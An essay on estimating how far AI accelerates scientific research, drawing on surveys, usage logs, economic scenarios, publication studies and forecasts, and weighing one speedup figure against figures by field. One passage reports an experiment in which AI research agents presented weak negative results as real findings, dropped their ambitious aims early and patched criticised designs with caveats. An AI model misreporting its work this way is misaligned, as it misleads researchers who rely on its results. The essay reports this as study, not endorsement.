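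OpenAI also asked respondents to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) reports that 21.6% expected the discovery to take three years or less with AI, a speedup of at least 3.3 times. Half expected it to take four to seven years, a speedup of 1.4 to 2.5 times.

Expectations differed by field in the direction that theory predicts. In mathematics and statistics, 31% of respondents expected the discovery within three years, compared with 28% in computing and 10% in engineering. But if the 250 respondents were spread evenly over the study's seven fields, each field had about 36, so the gap between mathematics and computing would be about one person, and the gap between mathematics and engineering about eight.

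The same people chose up to three factors that limit their work. The most common were lack of time or staff (51.8%) and lack of funding (43.8%), while 25.5% chose difficulty in validating or reproducing results.

### The backlog of untested hypotheses

In Google's survey, 44% of scientists said that over the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. Amdahl's law predicts such a shift when AI shortens the early steps. Nearly a quarter, and about a third in the physical sciences and engineering, said that physical experiments or data collection were now what held them back. Codreanu told Gamble that computational fields also have bottlenecks, such as computing power, good data and benchmarks.

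Forty-one percent reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. That is good evidence that ideas arrive faster than laboratories can test them, but it doesn't show that the ideas are worth testing. The study did not examine their quality, although Codreanu suspects that many are plausible. A backlog can also grow because scientists keep weak ideas that they would once have dropped.

A longer list of ideas leads to faster discovery only if the laboratory picks better ones from it. Codreanu thinks AI could help by scoring ideas on how feasible, new and valuable they are. Weighing these criteria against each other is difficult, because the easiest idea to test may also be the least important.

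OpenAI's records show that 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas during the study period. They asked it to propose a research question in about 23% of the messages about ideas, and to improve an idea they already had in about 36%. According to 许, Liao considers it an important open question how many AI-generated ideas end up in finished papers.

### Where scientists use AI most

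Anthropic's records cover ordinary Claude and Claude Code, a version for programming, in August and September 2026. Software sorted each session by field and by kind of work. For four of the eight kinds of work, the table compares the share of sessions with the share of research time that SciNet estimates. The session shares for ideas come from Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026).

| Kind of work | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
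|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Analysing data | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

The 528 surveyed scientists ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as the most important tasks for their results, but these are the tasks they use Claude for least, relative to the time spent on them. Usage depends on the product as well as the model's ability. In Claude Science, Anthropic's version for researchers, coming up with ideas accounts for 8% of sessions, about the same as its share of research time.

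Usage differs even more between fields than between tasks. Computer scientists are 4.3% of the world's researchers, but their subject accounts for 32.7% of research sessions in Claude Code, 7.6 times their share of researchers. For AI and machine learning alone, the ratio is nearly 13. Chemists and medical researchers use Claude less than their numbers would suggest. But the records cover only personal subscriptions, so they exclude scientists whose university or company pays for access.

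The software also makes sorting errors. In a test on 5,000 artificial transcripts, it identified the right field 83% of the time but the right task only 69% of the time. PyTorchKR reports that the main patterns hardly changed when Anthropic kept only the sessions classified with high confidence. OpenAI also used software to sort its messages, but its researchers could not check the results by hand because they did not read the messages, to protect privacy.

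Even perfectly sorted logs would measure use rather than benefit. A scientist may send one message and get a working program, or send thirty because the first answer was wrong. In OpenAI's study, scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or correct its answer after 31.8% of requests on average. When OpenAI asked about difficulties, respondents most often named the time spent checking and correcting (45.4%).

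People nevertheless often cite adoption figures as evidence of faster science. *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (Axios, January 2026) quotes a claim that rapid adoption and good results are signs of "a new acceleration phase" in science. However, AI slowed down the developers in METR's study, who had also adopted it.

### Anthropic's acceleration scenarios

Anthropic also modelled how much more research each field could produce with the same budget. Benjamin Jones, whose earlier budget model gave a speedup of 2.25 for infinitely productive machines, is one of the lead authors. 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026) describes the steps:

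1. Anthropic scored SciNet's 7,262 tasks by repeatedly comparing two pieces of research work and recording which one AI could do better. Language models made the judgements.
2. It used the scores to assign each task one of five levels of AI involvement, in which AI takes over 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the human hours.
3. It assumed that a researcher costs $95 an hour and an AI agent $30, and that the agent needs 0.2 hours to replace one human hour. An hour of human work that costs $95 therefore costs $6 when AI does it.
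4. An economic model converted the savings into extra research, allowing for the tasks that AI can't do.

In the first scenario, every scientist makes full use of current AI. In the other two, AI takes over either 75% or all of the work that isn't physical. The table gives the increase in output for three fields.

| Field | Current AI, fully adopted | 75% of non-physical work | All non-physical work |
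|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02 times | About 7 times | 15–16 times |
| Computer science | 1.96 times | Nearly 8 times | 15–16 times |
| Chemistry | 1.41 times | 2–3 times | 3–4 times |

In the first scenario, AI takes over between 27% and 52% of research hours, and simple arithmetic gives almost the same results as the model. If AI takes over 52% of the hours, the same amount of research costs 0.48 + 0.52 × 6/95 = 0.513 of the original budget. The full budget then buys 1.95 times as much research, close to the model's figure for computer science. At 27%, it buys 1.34 times as much, close to the model's lowest figure, 1.35 for the arts.

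The arts and anthropology (1.36) gain less than chemistry in this scenario, although they involve little laboratory work. Much of their work is interpretation, which a computer can't easily check. Anthropic found a correlation of 0.78 between its scores for AI ability and how well a task suits reinforcement learning. This is only weak evidence that automatic checking makes AI better at a task, because language models produced most of the study's main measures. If those models were biased towards rating AI as good at checkable tasks, their ratings alone would produce the correlation.

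In the third scenario, the arts catch up with computer science, and the laboratory fields fall far behind. Physical tasks take 38–41% of research hours in agriculture, biomedicine, chemistry and materials science, but at most about 4% in most other fields. The gap between laboratory and desk fields is therefore modest with current AI and grows as AI improves. Similarly, in the biomedical project of Hebenstreit and colleagues, the fixed months mattered more with faster AI.

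The 16-fold figure is really a ratio of two assumed prices. If AI does all the work in a field for $6 instead of $95, the same money buys 95/6, or 15.8 times, as much. Halving the assumed price of AI doubles the result. For laboratory fields, a CES function with a σ of 0.5, the value in Benjamin Jones's earlier paper, gives a result within Anthropic's range. If 40% of the work is physical, the cost of the old amount of research falls to

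(0.4 + 0.6 × √(6/95))² = 0.30

of what it was, so output rises 3.3-fold. Making AI free would raise this only to 6.25.

Radar Digital notes that the scenarios do not fully account for equipment and materials, or for the quality of the hypotheses. Equipment alone could change the answer greatly. If it takes a third of the budget, as in Benjamin Jones's earlier examples, and AI doesn't make it cheaper, the same formula gives a 4-fold increase instead of a 15.8-fold one for a field with no physical work, and a 2-fold increase instead of a 3.3-fold one for a laboratory field.

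These figures all measure output per dollar, which is closer to throughput than to speed. The third scenario also requires AI that can do everything in a project except the physical work. About 40% of the surveyed scientists expect models to complete entire research projects independently by 2030, and about 64% expect this by 2035, while 16% think models never will.

### More papers and faster progress

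Publication records don't rely on self-report. In *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined about two million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from 2018 to mid-2024. They used software to flag abstracts written in the style of a language model, then compared authors' output after their first flagged paper with that of similar authors who showed no sign of using AI.

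The scientists who had adopted AI posted about a third more papers on arXiv, which mainly serves physics, mathematics and computer science. They posted over 50% more on bioRxiv, which serves biology, and on SSRN, which mainly serves the social sciences. If paper counts measured research speedup, we would expect almost the reverse order, because AI helps most with research that a computer can check. Help with writing explains the pattern better, since the increase was largest, at 43% to 89% depending on the website, for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, many of whom write in English as a second language.

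The comparison may also exaggerate the effect. An author who posts more papers gives the software more chances to flag one, so productive authors are more likely to count as adopters. But the records end in mid-2024, and today's models can do much more of the research itself. Codreanu and colleagues note that publication data arrive late and track AI use imperfectly.

A laboratory can publish more papers without getting more results. Suppose it gets 12 results a year but writes up only the best six, two to a paper, because writing takes so long. If AI makes writing easier, the laboratory may write up eight results and publish four papers instead of three. That is a third more papers, but the laboratory has made no more discoveries, and the extra paper contains weaker results than the other three. It could also split the original six results into six papers.

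Extra papers take up other people's time too. Readers and editors could once treat polished writing as a rough sign of careful work. Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex writing went with a better chance of publication for papers written without AI, but a worse chance for those written with it. Someone therefore has to read the content closely, and the number of expert reviewers has not grown by a third. Over a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's study used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts, which many journals restrict or forbid, according to 许.

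Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a longer period in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*. They used a language model to identify which of 41 million natural science papers published since 1980 relied on AI methods. Most of the AI use was machine learning, such as image classification or structure prediction, rather than help from chatbots. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers and received 4.84 times as many citations as those who did not.

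These ratios don't measure speedup, because scientists with more money, data and collaborators are more likely to take up a new method and would publish more in any case. The economists who studied AlphaFold could compare proteins that its release affected differently, but no similar event separates AI users from other scientists across all fields.

Hao and colleagues also found that AI-assisted research covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than other research, and that later papers building on the same work engaged with each other 22% less. They attribute this to AI drawing scientists to questions with plenty of existing data. Google's survey also suggests narrowing. About half of its respondents said that AI encourages safer projects in their own work, although most also reported broader research agendas and greater ambition in their fields.

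A field can slow down even as each scientist gets faster if they study a narrower range of topics. Suppose 100 plant scientists each test a different fungus every year, and AI then lets each of them test three. If the AI steers them all towards the same 60 well-documented fungi, they will run 300 tests a year instead of 100 but cover 40 fewer fungi. The repeated tests make the results for those 60 more reliable, but scientists become less likely to test poorly documented fungi at all.

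## Forecasts and the case for and against one speedup figure for science

The speedups scientists report for 2026 are much smaller than those in some of the best-known forecasts. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) predicts 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. The US government's Genesis Mission aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, according to the Department of Energy (2025). Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025), which Google DeepMind commissioned, forecasts that AI assistants will make scientists at least 10–20% more productive at desk work. The table converts each figure into a speedup.

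| Source | What speeds up | Period | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Biology and medicine | 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" arrives | About 10; the extremes of the two ranges give 5 to 20 |
| Genesis Mission | American science and engineering | Late 2025 to 2035 | 2 by the end |
| Epoch AI | Desk tasks | By 2030 | At least 1.1 to 1.2 |

The gap between Amodei's figure and the Genesis target is wider than it looks from comparing 10 with 2. If productivity grows by a steady 7.2% a year, it doubles only at the end of the decade, and the ten years yield about 14 years of research at the old pace. Amodei expects 50 to 100 years' worth. Epoch AI's figure is a task speedup, and in a project that is two-thirds desk work it would give a project speedup of only 1.06 to 1.13.

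### Amodei's argument about returns to intelligence

Amodei's forecast covers the period after AI can match leading experts across most fields, so slow progress in biology so far is not evidence against it. He calls this level of AI "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) describes it as millions of copies of one model, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person and able to operate laboratory equipment, but still limited by how fast the physical world responds. In February 2026 he thought such AI was a few years away, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, by the essayist cpwalker, reports that Amodei was 90% confident it would exist within ten years.

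Amodei asks how much extra intelligence would help, as economists do about other resources. One more pilot, for example, adds very little to an air force that has run out of planes. He thinks the benefits of intelligence in biology are limited by slow experiments, poor data, the complexity of living things and, in clinical trials, by rules and bureaucracy. He expects AI to get around many of these limits over time, for example by developing cell tests that replace animal tests.

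His tenfold figure comes from his estimate for a small group of discoveries, mostly tools for measuring or altering living things, such as CRISPR gene editing. He thinks biologists make about one a year and that these discoveries drive more than half of progress in biology. He believes the rate could rise tenfold if there were many more talented researchers, for three reasons. The same few people tend to make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have been made years earlier. And many began as small, neglected projects, so a lack of money probably didn't hold them back.

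The evidence for this is mixed. Amodei says that CRISPR had been known since the 1980s, but that it took another 25 years for people to realize it could be used for gene editing. But biologists first showed by experiment that CRISPR was part of an immune system in 2007, and gene editing followed in 2012. Smarter researchers might have guessed its function sooner, but they would still have needed the experiments. His example of mRNA vaccines, whose inventor struggled to get support, suggests a fault in how institutions choose projects. Successful scientists also attract better staff and equipment, which helps them succeed again.

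It is also uncertain how much biology as a whole would speed up if major discoveries came faster. Suppose the major discoveries account for half of progress and come ten times as often, while everything else continues at the same pace. If the two halves add up, biology moves 5.5 times as fast. If all progress needs both kinds of work in sequence, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of only 1.8 times. Amodei gets 10 by assuming that the rest of biology and medicine mostly follows from the major discoveries.

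Amodei does not expect a hundredfold speedup, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and each needs several rounds of experiments. Suppose a discovery takes at least two years however clever the researchers are. Enough laboratories could make fifty independent discoveries in two years, but five discoveries that each depend on the last would take at least ten. Amodei believes most discoveries are independent. He is therefore open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one.

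### The Genesis Mission's target

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. It connects the Department of Energy's supercomputers, laboratories and data with AI systems. Officials have not defined "productivity and impact", and their descriptions of the target vary. Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026) quotes Under Secretary Darío Gil applying the target to America's "trillion dollar-a-year R&D engine", which is much larger than science because it includes companies' product development.

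The separate goals vary widely. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, a list of challenges from more than 15 agencies, sets a goal of designing, licensing and building nuclear reactors at least twice as fast. Decisions about the electricity grid would be made 20 to 100 times faster, and new materials would reach the market in months to a few years, rather than the many years to decades they take now. An earlier version, the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, suggested that AI could speed up the industrial production of biofuels and similar products "by orders of magnitude", but the later list omits that figure.

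The goal for drugs is to halve development time within ten years, "doubling the number of drug-based treatments". But faster development mainly brings each drug to patients sooner. A lasting rise in the number of new drugs per year would require more trials or a higher success rate.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, supports the mission but wants fewer priorities with measurable results. It points out that the Manhattan Project, to which the executive order compares the mission, had one goal, while the energy department originally listed 26. IFP also expects AI to help less in fields that lack data or instruments. By its count, the department had awarded $320 million and offered another $294 million. Together that is about 0.06% of a year's research and development spending of $1 trillion, so most of any national doubling would have to come from work the mission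 does not pay for.

### Epoch AI's forecasts and what happened

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, based its 10–20% figure on trials, beginning in late 2023, in which software engineers used an early AI coding assistant. It called the figure a minimum and warned that the evidence was uncertain. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* reports that six of seven studies of AI in software found gains of 20–70%, while METR's first trial found a slowdown.

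Scientists' own reports suggest that AI reached this minimum within about a year. The time savings reported in Google's survey imply a speedup of about 1.2 for the whole working week, not just desk tasks. OpenAI's respondents estimated a speedup of 1.9 for research tasks.

Epoch AI also made forecasts for four fields, mostly by extending the trend in AI's scores on standard tests.

| Field | Forecast in 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
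|---|---|---|
| Software | AI solves well-defined coding problems in 2026 and hours-long research engineering problems in 2027 | Public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers |
| Mathematics | AI helps with proofs; proving substantial results by itself is plausible before 2030 | AI has proved the Unique Games Conjecture and, with a mathematician's guidance, the Riemann hypothesis |
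| Molecular biology | AI soon predicts well how drugs bind to proteins; few if any drugs approved by 2030 benefit from the AI tools of 2025 | Prediction of binding has improved; there is no agreed example of an approved AI-designed drug |
| Weather | Forecasts improve at present ranges; rare events and new sources of data remain the main challenges | Forecasts stay useful for half a day to a day longer; heavy rain is still difficult |

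Mathematics advanced much faster than Epoch AI expected. In 2025, Epoch AI cited proving a substantial new theorem as an example of a task on which larger models had not yet shown much improvement, so there was no trend to extend. Its forecast of the order of the fields has held up better. It predicted that by 2030 anything digital in research would have advanced proportionally more than anything physical, and that was already true in 2026.

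There is little expert opinion on individual fields. The closest thing to a forecast by field is OpenAI's small survey of ChatGPT users, which is a poor substitute for a broad panel.

### Slow institutions

Blekhman doubts that better AI will soon make science much faster, partly because computers were slow to raise productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The gains arrived in the late 1990s, after firms had retrained their staff and reorganised their work. Blekhman expects science to follow the same course, possibly more slowly. He lists delays that AI barely affects, including legal agreements between universities over data and samples, visas for foreign researchers, and the years it takes to train a scientist.

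Suppose a laboratory waits 15 months for a grant and then spends 36 months on the project, 51 months in all. If AI halves the project's length, the total falls to 33 months, a speedup of 1.5. If the funder instead decides in one month, the total falls to 37 months, a speedup of 1.4. With both changes, it falls to 19 months, a speedup of 2.7. Faster decisions therefore become more valuable as AI improves.

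The example exaggerates the harm from waiting, because most laboratories work on other projects in the meantime. Slow funding therefore increases turnaround time more than it reduces throughput. Blekhman's argument also applies mainly to biomedical research. A mathematician with a Lean proof does not need ethics committee approval, and OpenAI released hundreds of results without waiting for a journal.

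Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that people and organisations will determine the pace, but they treat this as the start of the analysis. If clinical trials delay new drugs, for example, they want to know what prevents simulated tests from replacing part of a trial and how regulators could change. They criticise forecasts of a compressed century for often ignoring such obstacles, which is a little unfair to Amodei, who names most of them. They disagree with him mainly about how quickly the obstacles can be removed. Amodei expects very capable AI to help remove them within years, while Kapoor and colleagues think the speed of human and organisational change matters more than AI's abilities.

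### Checkable and open-ended work within one field

Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. If they are right, even a speedup figure for one field can mislead, because nearly every field contains both kinds of work.

Their main evidence comes from AI research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each paper, an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and web access. The original researchers then graded the agents' versions. They were well placed to judge because they had spent months on the same questions, and ordinary conference reviewing is unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees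 judge the same papers, the results implied that a second review would reject about half of the accepted papers.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the graders clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents understood the questions and proposed directions similar to those the human researchers had taken. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as real findings. In both projects, the agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of the money unspent. When AI reviewers criticised a study's design, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning it. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended in much the same way.

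Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Newer models have since come out. Still, the experiment shows why a speedup in engineering may not carry over to a whole project. If engineering takes 60% of an AI research project and agents do it 20 times faster, the project speedup is 2.3, provided people do the rest as well as before. If the agents do everything and the paper is worthless, there is no speedup because the project has produced no useful result.

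Other fields show a similar gap. cpwalker cites tests of Kosmos in which 85% of its statements about data analysis were accurate, but only 57.9% of those interpreting the results were. The essay's main example of interpretation is Mercury's orbit, which does not quite fit Newton's theory of gravity. Most physicists looked for a hidden planet, while Einstein proposed that mass curves space and time. No automatic test could have shown, during a model's training, which kind of explanation was more promising.

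This kind of evidence goes out of date quickly, though. The same essay, from spring 2026, quotes Terence Tao saying that AI alone had stopped producing solutions to Erdős problems. By October, single prompts had produced most of the results in OpenAI's large release.

### Four averages of the same speedups

Even if the exact speedup for every field were known, there would be more than one way to combine them into a single figure for science. For example, research in three equally funded fields might become 10 times, 2 times and 1.2 times as fast. A seed company needs work from all three to develop a drought-resistant bean: software to predict resistance from DNA, laboratory work on a protein, and a field trial. Each used to take 12 months, but the software now takes 1.2 months, the laboratory work 6 and the field trial 10.

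If each job has to wait for the previous one, the total falls from 36 months to 17.2, a speedup of 2.1, which is the harmonic mean of the three speedups. If the company starts all three jobs at once, it has to wait for the field trial, so the total falls from 12 months to 10, a speedup of 1.2.

A research minister may care more about how much the three fields produce. If each used to produce one result a year, they now produce 10, 2 and 1.2, so the yearly total has risen from 3 to 13.2. That is a 4.4-fold increase, which is the arithmetic mean of the three speedups. This figure counts a piece of software and a field trial as equally valuable because each used to take a year.

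The geometric mean is the cube root of 10 × 2 × 1.2, or about 2.9. It suits cases where value comes from combining results. If each new product combines one result from every field, the number of possible products per year rises from 1 to 24, just as it would if all three fields became about 2.9 times as fast.

| Average | Speedup | Question it answers | Matching σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 4.4 | How much more do the fields produce, valued at the old cost? | Infinite |
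| Geometric mean | 2.9 | What equal speedup in every field would create as many combinations of results? | 1 |
| Harmonic mean | 2.1 | How much sooner does a project finish if it passes through the fields in turn? | 0.5 |
| Slowest field | 1.2 | How much sooner does a product arrive if it waits for all the fields at once? | 0 |

The last column links these averages to the CES function behind the weak-link models. Each average is that function with a different elasticity of substitution, σ, so choosing an average means assuming how easily results from one field can replace results from another. The arithmetic mean assumes that results are perfect substitutes, so that enough extra software could make up for a missing field trial, which is unlikely to be true for bean growing.

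The choice of mean matters more as the gap between the fastest field and the others widens. If software goes from 10 times to 100 times as fast, the arithmetic mean rises from 4.4 to 34.4, but the harmonic mean rises only from 2.1 to 2.2. Improving the field trial's speedup from 1.2 to 1.5 instead would raise the harmonic mean to 2.4.

### Weights, and why cheap results count for less

Real fields are not equally large, so an average also needs weights. The table applies three sets of invented weights to the same speedups.

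| Weights based on | Fast field | Middle field | Slow field | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 33% | 33% | 33% | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| Researchers | 30% | 40% | 30% | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| Spending | 10% | 30% | 60% | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Social value | 5% | 15% | 80% | 1.8 | 1.3 |

A funder who wants to know what a budget now buys would weight each field's speedup by spending. That gives little weight to mathematics, which needs few expensive instruments, and a lot to clinical trials. Weighting by the number of researchers shows how much the work of a typical scientist has changed. Computer scientists are only 4.3% of the world's researchers, so if their field became 10 times as fast and every other field 1.2 times, the arithmetic mean would be 1.6.

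The public presumably cares most about social value, but nobody knows how to measure it. People would have to agree on how much a cancer drug is worth compared with a theorem, and a theorem's uses may not appear for decades.

The speedup itself also changes the weights. Suppose each of the three fields used to spend $100 million a year on 100 results. The fast field can now produce 1,000 results for the same money, at $100,000 each. If other people can use only 200 of them, the field needs only $20 million to produce those. Its share of spending then falls from a third to 9%, and the spending-weighted arithmetic mean falls from 4.4 to 2.4, although no field has slowed down.

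Price statisticians face a similar problem with computers, whose weight in an index depends on whether they use spending from before or after prices fell. An average speedup that uses weights from before the speedup tends to overstate the gain, because the thousandth result counts as much as the first. Using later weights can hide how much researchers gained from the results they did use. Mathematics may already be close to the point where additional results are worth less, since mathematicians will probably read most of the papers in OpenAI's October release less closely than they would have read a single proof of that kind two years earlier.

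### The case for a single figure

Some decisions require a combined speedup figure. Economists who model long-run growth treat new ideas as the main source of higher incomes, and many of their models use a single rate of idea production for the whole economy. A finance ministry that wants to know whether AI will help pay for pensions needs the nine separate speedups combined. Amodei says he has been told that an extra half percentage point of annual productivity growth would transform projections for American pensions and public healthcare.

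Separate figures for each field can also leave out how fields help one another. IFP notes, for example, that AlphaFold depended on results from decades of slow laboratory work, collected in an archive that Brookhaven National Laboratory started.

In the bean example, suppose programmers use their tenfold speedup to build a reliable simulation that replaces four of the field trial's ten months. The trial then takes six months, half its original length, and a product that waits for all three fields arrives twice as fast instead of 1.2 times as fast. A table of speedups by field would list this gain under field trials, although it came from software. A figure for the whole system includes the gain once, so nobody has to assign it to a field.

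cpwalker uses the work of the economic historian Joel Mokyr to argue that such exchanges matter more for lasting progress than the cleverness of individual researchers. In Mokyr's account, knowledge grew steadily after the Enlightenment because institutions connected people who understood nature with people who made things. If that is right, speedups confined to separate fields may fade, while faster exchange between them could keep progress growing. An index for all of science might detect the difference over time.

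A single number is probably most useful for tracking change over time. Statisticians can tell whether an economy is growing without a perfect definition of output, as long as they measure it the same way every year. METR relied on a similar index when it estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. If a science index rose from 1.3 to 1.6 in two years, that would show acceleration even if researchers disagreed about exactly what 1.3 meant.

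### The case against it

In the bean example, the same facts gave speedup figures from 1.2 to 4.4. Two honest analysts could therefore report figures almost four times apart, and a reader who saw only one would not know which assumptions had produced it. Publishing the formula would fix this only if people remembered it along with the figure, and headline figures are seldom repeated with their formulas. For example, the claim that AlphaFold did a billion years of PhD research spread much further than the multiplication behind it.

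Using one figure to track speedup over time has a similar weakness. If the fast field goes from 10 to 16 times as fast and the others do not change, the arithmetic mean rises from 4.4 to 6.4. The index would show science accelerating by nearly half, even though patients would get new drugs no sooner.

Science also has no common unit of output. Publication counts are a poor measure, as Blekhman also argues, and citations, patents and approved drugs each leave out most fields. The three forecasts measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. Amodei's counts years of progress, Epoch AI's concerns the productivity of desk work, and Anthropic's scenarios estimate output for a fixed budget.

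A single figure can also lead to bad decisions. Blekhman worries that university administrators will expect more results from fewer people, and that funders will count on AI to make up for budget cuts. Suppose a government believes that science has become 4.4 times as productive and cuts every field's budget by half. The software field can still produce five times as much as before, but field trials, which are only 1.2 times as productive, produce 40% less. Any product that needs a field trial becomes harder to develop, even with more software available.

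Spillovers do connect the fields, so the argument that they justify a single figure is harder to dismiss, but an average doesn't measure them. To find out whether faster software speeds up field trials, someone has to time the trials that use it, which requires collecting separate figures anyway. Anyone can calculate an average from those figures later, but the calculation can't be reversed. For most purposes, then, it is better to publish the separate figures, with a combined one for those who need it and can state their weights.

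### Figures by field or by rate-limiting step

The simplest alternative is one figure per field. The Genesis Mission's goals come close to this, since people can check a twofold speedup for nuclear reactors against elapsed time. But fields are often too broad for a single figure. Drug development includes treatments for skin diseases, where patients respond within weeks, and for osteoporosis, where researchers wait years for fractures. AI research includes coding that agents do well and decisions about research direction that they make badly.

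Sorting projects by what holds them up gives more useful groups.

| Rate-limiting step | Example | What could shorten it | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Training a model to test an idea | More chips, or smaller experiments that predict large ones | Time and cost per experiment |
| Judgment | Choosing a promising research question | AI that makes better choices | Share of projects that experts accept |
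| Handling samples | Mixing and heating powders | Robots | Turnaround time and usable results per week |
| Growth or follow-up | Waiting for crops or fractures | Simulations, early signs that predict the outcome, fewer rounds | Number of rounds and length of each |
| Permission and money | Waiting for a grant or ethics approval | Faster decisions | Days from application to decision |
| Instruments and events | Building a telescope, waiting for a drought | Better use of old data, more sites | Years until enough data exist |

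An osteoporosis trial and a forest study belong to different fields, but both take a long time because the outcome they measure is slow to appear. An early sign that reliably predicts the outcome would help both, while a better robot would do little for either. The table also shows where a new AI model should make a difference. It may remove a shortage of judgment, but it will not shorten the wait for a committee to meet.

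Projects can move between rows. If robots take over the handling of samples, a materials laboratory may then have to wait for someone to interpret the results, as happened at A-Lab. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the measurements regularly on similar projects. Kirgis and colleagues plan to do something like this for AI research by giving newer models more unpublished questions. In slower fields, a useful record could start with the dates on which each project received its money, ran its first experiment and had a result confirmed by another laboratory.
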